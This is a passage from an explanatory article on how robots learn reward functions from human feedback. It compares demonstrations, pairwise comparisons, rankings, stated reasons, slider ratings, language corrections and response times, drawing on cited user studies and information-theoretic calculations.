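In the second, the robot kept the demonstration and asked the user to rank it with two new trajectories. Her favourite of the three then replaced the demonstration in the next question, so every question included at least one reasonable trajectory. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. When the robot started from the worst of 100 driving demonstrations, it learned as much from ten of these questions as from far more than 25 ordinary ones. When it started from the best, ten of these questions were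 as informative as about 20 ordinary ones.

### The study with a real arm

Fifteen people then taught a physical robot arm with seven joints to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, which participants gave by steering the arm with a keyboard. The other, DemPref, learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers so that simulated users would teach both systems about equally well. They then moved the obstacle or goal and showed participants how the arm behaved under each system.

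Participants significantly preferred the DemPref robot's performance and would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.0201 for both). A split of 12 to 3 would give this p-value. Many participants had trouble steering the arm, and in many cases the robot that learned only from demonstrations made no move toward the goal. Its learned reward often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which was closer to the arm in one of the tests than it had been in training.

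Participants did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so they spent roughly 11 minutes waiting, and several complained. One also found the questions hard to understand.

Comparisons may still be easier than demonstrations despite this result. DemPref users also had to steer the arm once, and their ratings covered the waiting as well as the answering. With only 15 people, the study could also have missed a real difference. It gives better evidence that adding comparisons can make up for poor demonstrations.

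### With unlimited answers, comparisons reveal more

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if the user never errs and the robot can ask for unlimited feedback, comparisons between all pairs of trajectories leave fewer possible reward weights than demonstrations of all the best trajectories. This seems to contradict the claim that comparisons are less informative.

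A demonstration shows that the best trajectory is better than every alternative with the same starting point. Comparisons can establish each of those facts separately, so they can rule out at least as many reward functions. They can also show which of two inferior trajectories is better, which a demonstration may not reveal.

On the road with three trajectories, the passenger's demonstration of following leaves directions from 45° to 72° possible. Comparing following with each of the other two trajectories leaves the same range. Her preference for crawling over overtaking, which the demonstration doesn't show, rules out everything below 53° and narrows the range from 27° to 18°.

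Comparisons do not always have this advantage. In the example where the trajectories fill a disc, one error-free demonstration gives the exact direction, so comparisons cannot improve on it. Larian and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that at least one comparison would add information that the demonstrations do not imply. They prove similar results for corrections and for emergency stops, where the user halts the robot partway through a trajectory.

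The two claims are compatible because one concerns a single answer and the other concerns all possible answers. On this road, the passenger's single demonstration carried 3.8 bits, while all three comparisons together carry 4.3 bits. With 100 trajectories there are 4,950 pairs, so even a patient user may never answer enough comparisons for the robot to get close to the information they would provide together.

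Larian and colleagues also tested finite amounts of data, in a small grid with two features. They gave the robot between 1 and 20 randomly chosen demonstrations or comparisons and repeated this 100 times for each number. Demonstrations left the smallest range of possible weights every time the number was increased, and one was enough to make the range narrow. Comparisons came close only from about 15 onwards. They did not overtake demonstrations in these measurements, although the researchers write at one point that they do as the number grows.

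Choosing comparisons at random makes them less informative than they could be. With two features and error-free answers, five well-chosen comparisons can narrow the direction from 360° to about 11°. The experiment therefore shows how much more a typical demonstration reveals than a typical comparison, but not how many comparisons a robot would need if it chose them well.

Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the robot with reward weights that fail in a second, if some difference between trajectories is possible only in the second. They used a simulated teacher that knows the true reward to test a teaching method that selects environments first and then feedback within them. In a set of grid environments, the method needed an average of 4.3 environments with demonstrations and 6.3 with comparisons. With either kind of feedback, the robot then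 had zero regret in grids it had not seen.

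## Answers that say more than which trajectory is better

A passenger can tell the robot more than which of two drives she prefers. She can rank several drives, explain her choice, show how strong her preference is or say what the car should change. The robot still chooses the drives she watches, so she doesn't need to steer well. An answer with K possible values carries at most log₂ K bits. As with comparisons, it carries less if she makes mistakes or her answer is predictable.

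### Picking the best of several, or ranking them

K trajectories can be ranked in K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits, while picking the best carries at most log₂ K. In simulations by Palan and colleagues, ranking three trajectories taught the robot about as much as picking the best of five, and requires watching two fewer videos.

The noisily rational formula for a choice from a larger set covers picking the best. For a ranking, the usual model treats the answer as a series of such choices. The user picks the best of all K trajectories, then the best of those left, and so on:

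P(A, then B, then C) = P(A chosen from A, B, C) × P(B chosen from B, C).

The table applies this model to six equally likely users, who each rank the same three trajectories in a different order. Adjacent trajectories in a user's ranking differ by βΔ = 2, so the user judges an adjacent pair correctly 88% of the time.

| What the user does | Videos watched | Limit (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Gain per video |
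|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two | 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Picks the best of three | 3 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Ranks three | 3 | 2.58 | 1.47 | 0.49 |

Picking the best of three trajectories is barely more efficient per video than comparing two. Ranking all three is over 60% more efficient, because the user also reports how the two losing trajectories compare. But the user has to remember three motions and make the close comparisons as well as the easy ones. For long drives, this extra demand on memory and attention may cancel the benefit.

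### Giving a reason

When the passenger prefers following to overtaking, the robot can't tell whether she wants more room or less speed. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* proposes that, after each comparison, the robot ask her to pick from a list the feature most responsible for her preference.

The model assumes that she tends to name the feature that contributes most to the reward difference. If dᵢ is the difference between the two trajectories on feature i, then

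P(feature i named) ∝ exp(β_f × |wᵢdᵢ|),

where β_f is a separate rationality coefficient for reasons. The robot multiplies this probability by the probability of her choice and updates its belief with the product. This treats the two answers as independent once the weights are known, so a user can pick the wrong trajectory and still name the right feature.

For the passenger, speed contributes 0.25 to the difference between the two drives and distance from other cars contributes 0.43, so she names distance as her reason. Her choice alone left every direction from 45° to 225°. Her reason rules out everyone who cares more about speed, whether they prefer driving faster or slower, which leaves 45° to 135°. Earlier, the robot needed a second comparison to narrow the range that much.

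With seven features, a reason can add at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, to the one bit from the comparison, for a total of 3.8. It adds that much only if all seven features are equally likely to be the reason. If the trajectories differ in only two features, a reason adds at most one bit, and if they differ in only one, it adds nothing because there is only one possible reason.

Basu and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated passengers. They prepared about 7,000 questions using trajectories that were each the best under one of 19 plausible reward functions in one of 40 traffic situations. For each of 20 sets of true weights, the robot asked up to 40 questions, chosen by volume removal. When users never erred, feature questions led to significantly better results on all four measures: the probability the robot assigned to the true weights, the probability it assigned to weights close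 to them, the match between learned and true weights, and regret.

To simulate realistic mistakes, the researchers ran a pilot study with a few people. They estimated each person's weights, collected more answers and found the β that best fit those answers. It was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with feature questions. At a reward difference of 1, a β of 1.6 gives 83% correct answers and a β of 5.65 gives 99.6%.

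Basu and colleagues had not expected this and offer two explanations. To make the reasons more useful, their method picked pairs that differed in very few features, and such pairs may be easier to compare. Most pilot users also believed that thinking about the features made them better at comparing (the average rating for that statement was 6.0 out of 7). If the pairs were easier, a robot could show the same pairs without asking for reasons. But if naming a feature improves users' judgement, the extra question is worth asking even when the robot learns little from the reason itself.

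Feature questions again gave significantly better results on all four measures in the noisy simulations, but the simulated users also compared trajectories more reliably with feature questions (β = 5.65) than without them (β = 1.6). On an evenly balanced question with a reward difference of 1, that change alone raises the information in the choice from 0.35 to 0.97 bits. The noisy simulations therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the reasons, but the simulations with error-free users can, because both methods received perfect comparisons there.

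In another experiment, users compared trajectories perfectly but named features with varying accuracy. When they named features at random, the robot learned about as well as it did from comparisons alone, and its learning improved steadily as they named features more reliably. The robot assumed β_f = 2.5 throughout, which is cautious compared with the 3.8 estimated from the pilot study.

Reasons are harder to give when several features matter about equally, so Basu and colleagues also let simulated users answer "I don't know". For one set of true weights, the robot then assigned a probability of 0.8 to weights close to the truth after 40 questions, up from 0.6 without this option. But when the robot also accounted for possible skips in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.23, about as bad as with no feature questions. The researchers suspect that volume removal works poorly with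 this more detailed model of the user. That fits the flaw that Bıyık and colleagues found in volume removal a year later.

Ten students with at least a year of driving experience then answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with feature questions, which they could skip. In ten new traffic situations, they chose the trajectory learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on all four statements about the driving. They found the feature questions useful (5.8 out of 7) and thought the questions helped them compare (6.3).

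The study matched the two methods on the number of questions but not on time. With feature questions, participants gave up to 40 answers instead of 20, and the researchers do not report how long they took. If a plain comparison takes 12 seconds and choosing a reason adds six, a user could answer 30 plain comparisons in the time that 20 richer ones take. The ten extra comparisons might have closed some of the gap between the methods.

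Feature questions also need features that people can understand. A passenger can choose "distance from other cars" from a list, but not an unnamed quantity inside a neural network. If her reason, such as jerky steering, is missing from the list, she has to skip the question or give a misleading answer.

### Showing how much better one trajectory is

A choice does not show how strongly the passenger prefers following. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the two buttons with a slider. Each end means a strong preference for one of the trajectories, and the middle means no preference. The slider runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 21 positions, so each answer can carry at most 4.4 bits.

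In their model, a user who never errs sets the slider to

ψ = Δ / (α × largest possible Δ),

and stops at the end of the scale if the formula gives a value beyond it. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily she uses the extremes. At α = 0.5, she moves the slider all the way for any difference at least half as large as the largest possible one. A real user's answer is ψ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, rounded to the nearest position. The robot has to learn α along with the weights, because a cautious user with a strong preference and a dramatic user with a weak one can leave the slider in the same place.

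The largest possible reward difference for the passenger is 1.37, and following beats overtaking by 0.18. At α = 1, she should set the slider 0.13 of the way towards following, which rounds to 0.1. If the robot knows α and she makes no error, that answer leaves only directions from 51° to 62° and from 208° to 219°. These ranges cover 22° of the circle, compared with 180° after a plain choice, so the answer gives about 4 bits of information.

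Users don't place a slider that exactly. The estimated σ for three pilot users was 0.35, or three and a half steps of the scale. The same preference could easily produce a 0.1 on one question and a 0.5 on another, so the robot can learn almost nothing from the difference between 0.2 and 0.3. The next table shows how much of the slider's advantage remains with such errors. It assumes that the robot knows α and σ and considers every error-free position equally likely beforehand. It also assumes that a user choosing among three answers says "about equal" when her impression falls in the middle half of the scale.

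| σ | Two answers (bits) | Three answers (bits) | Slider with 21 positions (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1.24 | 2.3 |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.9 |

An error-free slider carries almost three times as much information as a choice among three answers, but only a third more when the user's inconsistency is σ = 0.35. Adding finer positions would not help, because her inconsistency already makes the existing positions hard to tell apart.

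Wilde and colleagues ran their main simulations with the more favourable σ of 0.1, on a driving task with ten features. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, the slider raised the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights from 0.77 to 0.86 according to the paper's text, or from 0.79 to 0.90 according to its results table. The share of the best possible reward rose only from 0.97 to 1, since the robot had already learned to drive well after three answers. With σ = 0.3, all methods did worse, and the slider kept some advantage in cosine similarity but almost none in predicting new answers. The researchers point out, though, that the prediction measure hardly penalizes bad predictions when answers are very noisy.

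In two online user studies, people taught a Fetch robot, a one-armed mobile robot, how to serve a drink. They cared about things such as which drink it brought, how fast it moved and whether it carried the drink over a pan. Each participant answered ten questions per method. In the first study, 18 people answered randomly chosen questions with the slider and with three buttons, and also used the slider for questions chosen by information gain. In the second, 14 people used the slider and the buttons for questions chosen by information gain.

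| Measure | Slider | Three answers | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of new answers, random questions | −36.2 | −51.2 | yes |
| Log-likelihood of new answers, chosen questions | −28.8 | −46.0 | yes |
| Rating of the robot's best trajectory, random questions (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.9 | no |
| Rating of the robot's best trajectory, chosen questions (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.2 | no |
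| Ease, first study (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.5 | yes |
| Ease, second study (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 4.6 | yes |

The log-likelihood measures how well the learned reward function predicted ten further slider answers, and values closer to zero are better. If the logarithms are natural, a robot that assigned equal probability to all 21 positions would score −30.4. By that standard, even the best slider result was only slightly better than a uniform guess, and training on three answers gave worse predictions than a uniform guess. A robot trained only on buttons has presumably learned little about how far each person pushes a slider, which may explain part of the difference between the two formats. But the slider still led to significantly better predictions when the researchers tested the first study's data on a mixture of slider and button answers.

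Participants found the slider harder to use but no more expressive, and they did not significantly prefer the behaviour learned from it. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple, because ten answers of either kind were enough to find a good trajectory. On this evidence, the slider helps a robot that has to predict what someone will think of many trajectories, but may not help one that only has to perform a single task well.

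### Saying what to change

People usually explain what they want in words, such as "move farther from the stove", rather than with a slider. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) teach a robot to learn from such remarks. The user watches one trajectory and types a phrase describing how to improve it.

The robot first has to connect words with motions. The researchers train one neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, z, and adapt an existing language model to turn each phrase into another list, p, of the same length. The training examples each contain two trajectories and a phrase that describes how the second differs from the first, such as "move faster". Training raises the value of

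1 / (1 + exp(−p · (z₂ − z₁))),

so the numbers for "move faster" come to point from slower trajectories towards faster ones. The phrases in these examples express no preference. They only describe differences, so the same training serves users who like speed and users who don't.

To learn a reward function, the robot adds the vector for the user's phrase, p, to the vector for the trajectory she watched, z. The sum, z + p, represents an imaginary trajectory with the change she asked for. The robot then treats her phrase as several comparisons under the noisily rational model. She prefers the improved trajectory to the one she saw, and presumably to those that other phrases would have produced, because she could have asked for those changes and did not. If the passenger watches the car overtake and types "leave more room", the robot learns that she values room and that, at this moment, she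 values it more than a change of speed.

Free text has no fixed limit in bits, but a large vocabulary can make the robot seem to learn more than it does. Yang and colleagues used 496 sentences in their study with a real robot arm, and a choice among that many could carry almost 9 bits. But the sentences described changes in only three features: speed, distance from a pan, and success at picking up a spoon. Different wordings of the same change, such as "speed up" and "go faster", reflect the user's writing style and add no information about her preferences. Each feature could change in two directions, so the sentences had six basic meanings, and a choice among six carries at most 2.6 bits.

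Ten people taught the arm to pick up the spoon without passing over the pan. They gave 20 comparisons in one session and 20 typed remarks in the other, and half of them started with comparisons. The robot chose all the trajectories at random. Participants scored the language method 23.9% higher on average in a survey that covered topics such as how quickly the robot adapted and how much they trusted it. They also rated the robot's best trajectory after every five comparisons or remarks, and these ratings were significantly higher with language over the whole session.

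Yang and colleagues also found that participants took 11.3% less time per question on average with language than with comparisons, even including the typing, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. The longer journal version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), adds that people also spent time thinking about pairs of nearly equal trajectories. Response times varied more with language, partly because some people wrote long sentences. Nine of the ten participants found language time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for language.

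This is good evidence that remarks can teach a robot more than randomly chosen comparisons in less time. It doesn't show whether the same is true against comparisons chosen by information gain. The user's time also excludes the researchers' preparation. Before the first participant typed anything, they had collected 321 trajectories of the arm and generated sentences from features they had designed by hand.

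Hirota and colleagues extended information gain to language, so that the robot picks the trajectory whose criticism should teach it the most. They assume that the better a phrase describes the change from the trajectory a user saw to her ideal one, the more likely she is to say it. In simulations, the robot learned faster when it chose trajectories this way. In a study with ten people and a real robot arm, survey scores were 8.31% higher than with random trajectories, but ratings of the robot's behaviour were not significantly better. The arm had only 32 trajectories to show and asked 20 questions, so random selection would have covered many of the same ones.

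The method can interpret remarks about objects and features included in its training, and it assumes that each remark concerns one feature. "Be careful around that stove" is harder to interpret because it could mean that the robot should slow down, keep its distance or both. Hirota and colleagues suggest that a large language model could identify the features such a remark refers to.

### Timing the answer

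A robot can also estimate how strong the user's preference is by recording how long she takes to answer, which requires nothing extra from her. People usually decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are nearly equal.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) builds on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, the user gathers evidence while she thinks. The evidence starts at zero, drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward difference Δ, and wobbles at random on the way. She chooses the first option when it reaches a barrier at a, and the second when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a higher barrier, so she takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. The model implies

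P(first chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aΔ)),

average decision time = (a/Δ) × tanh(aΔ),

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. The average is a² when the options are tied. The first formula is the noisily rational model with β = 2a, so drift-diffusion keeps the standard account of choices and adds a prediction about time.

The probability of observing a choice c (1 or −1) and decision time t depends on Δ through the factor exp(aΔc − Δ²t/2). The derivative of this factor's logarithm with respect to Δ is ac − Δt. The average square of that derivative is the Fisher information in the choice and time together, and it equals the average decision time. The Fisher information in the choice alone is a² × (1 − tanh²(aΔ)), so the difference between the two is what the time adds. The table uses the information in an answer to a tie as its unit.

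| βΔ | Correct choices | Choice alone | Choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.33 |

When preferences are strong, the user makes the same choice almost every time, so only her decision time shows whether one trajectory is better or far better. At βΔ = 6, her choice and decision time together give more than 30 times as much information as her choice alone. Near a tie, decision time adds nothing, because she decides slowly whichever trajectory is slightly better, and only her choice indicates which one it is.

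In the earlier example, where the user compared a good ride and a mediocre one each with a terrible one, using average decision times would cut the answers needed per ride from 2,000 to about 95. Comparing the good ride directly with the mediocre one still takes only 15 answers. Timing therefore helps more when the questions are badly chosen.

The 2024 method divides the average choice for each pair by the average decision time to estimate Δ/a, then fits the weights to these estimates with ordinary linear regression. The researchers tested it using three datasets of people's choices between foods. In one, 42 people chose between gambles that would give them one of two foods. In another, 31 people compared 17 snacks with a reference snack, ten times each. They fitted the model to each person and simulated new answers and decision times from the fitted models. Across the three datasets, the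 learner identified the best option more often when it used decision times.

These simulations limited total response time rather than the number of questions, so they measure learning per minute more directly than most studies of richer answers. In them, a learner that concentrated on pairs it estimated to be nearly tied did worse than one that did not, partly because such questions take longer to answer and partly because it couldn't reliably identify them.

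Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the idea to questions that the learner does not choose and to rewards represented by a neural network. For linear rewards, they prove that the error from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when response times are also used. Using response times is thus another way to avoid the exponential growth that arises when one answer is almost certain. Their method first makes a rough estimate of the rewards and average times, then corrects it with a formula in which small errors in that estimate largely cancel. They report better results than with choices alone on synthetic data and on a task about preferences between images.

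None of these timing results came from people watching robots. In the snack data, people spent an average of 0.4 seconds on everything other than deciding, including recognizing the pictures. Comparing two robot videos takes about 12 seconds, probably most of it spent watching. If watching takes 11 of those seconds, deciding in half a second instead of one shortens the total by only 4%. The robot would have to separate deciding from watching, which is hard when a user makes up her mind halfway through the second video. It would also mistake a delay caused by distraction for a weak preference.

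### Information per minute

A richer answer saves the user time only if it increases the information by a larger factor than it increases the time. The next table shows how long each type of answer could take and still give as much information per second as plain comparisons that take 12 seconds each. The ranking and the choice of the best of three use the model from the start of this section. When the user also gives a reason, the pair differs in two features, and she gets both her choice and her reason right 88% of the time. The slider has σ = 0.35 and replaces a choice between two answers.

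| Answer | Information compared with a plain choice | Longest time that is still worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 1.6 times | 19 s |
| Ranking of three | 2.4 times | 29 s |
| Choice and reason | 2.0 times | 24 s |
| Slider | 1.7 times | 20 s |

If watching takes up nearly all of the 12 seconds, a third video brings the total to about 18. Picking the best of three then barely breaks even, while ranking leaves 11 seconds to work out the order. Feature questions probably gain information per minute, because a reason needs no further video and few people would need 12 seconds to choose one from a short list. The slider probably does too, unless people take a long time deciding where to put it. These are estimates, because neither Basu and colleagues nor Wilde and colleagues report answer times. Only the language study measured both learning and time with people and a physical robot,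 and the richer answer was better on both.

The time users wait for each question also affects whether to ask for a richer answer. If the robot spends 36 seconds computing each driving question, as in the study by Biyik and colleagues, a few more seconds of answering add little to the total time, and a richer answer is almost always worth having. However, scoring a question by information gain means summing over every possible answer, so a slider with 21 positions requires about ten times as many probabilities as a choice between two.

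These ratios also shrink as the robot learns, because its most useful pairs are then nearly tied. For such pairs, decision times add nothing, and an ideal slider carries at most 1.57 times as much information as a choice if errors are normally distributed. Reasons have a similar limit. To estimate the ratio between two weights precisely, the robot needs a pair in which both features contribute almost equally, and the user then names one of them almost at random. Halving a small error still takes about four times as many answers, though each answer may carry more information.
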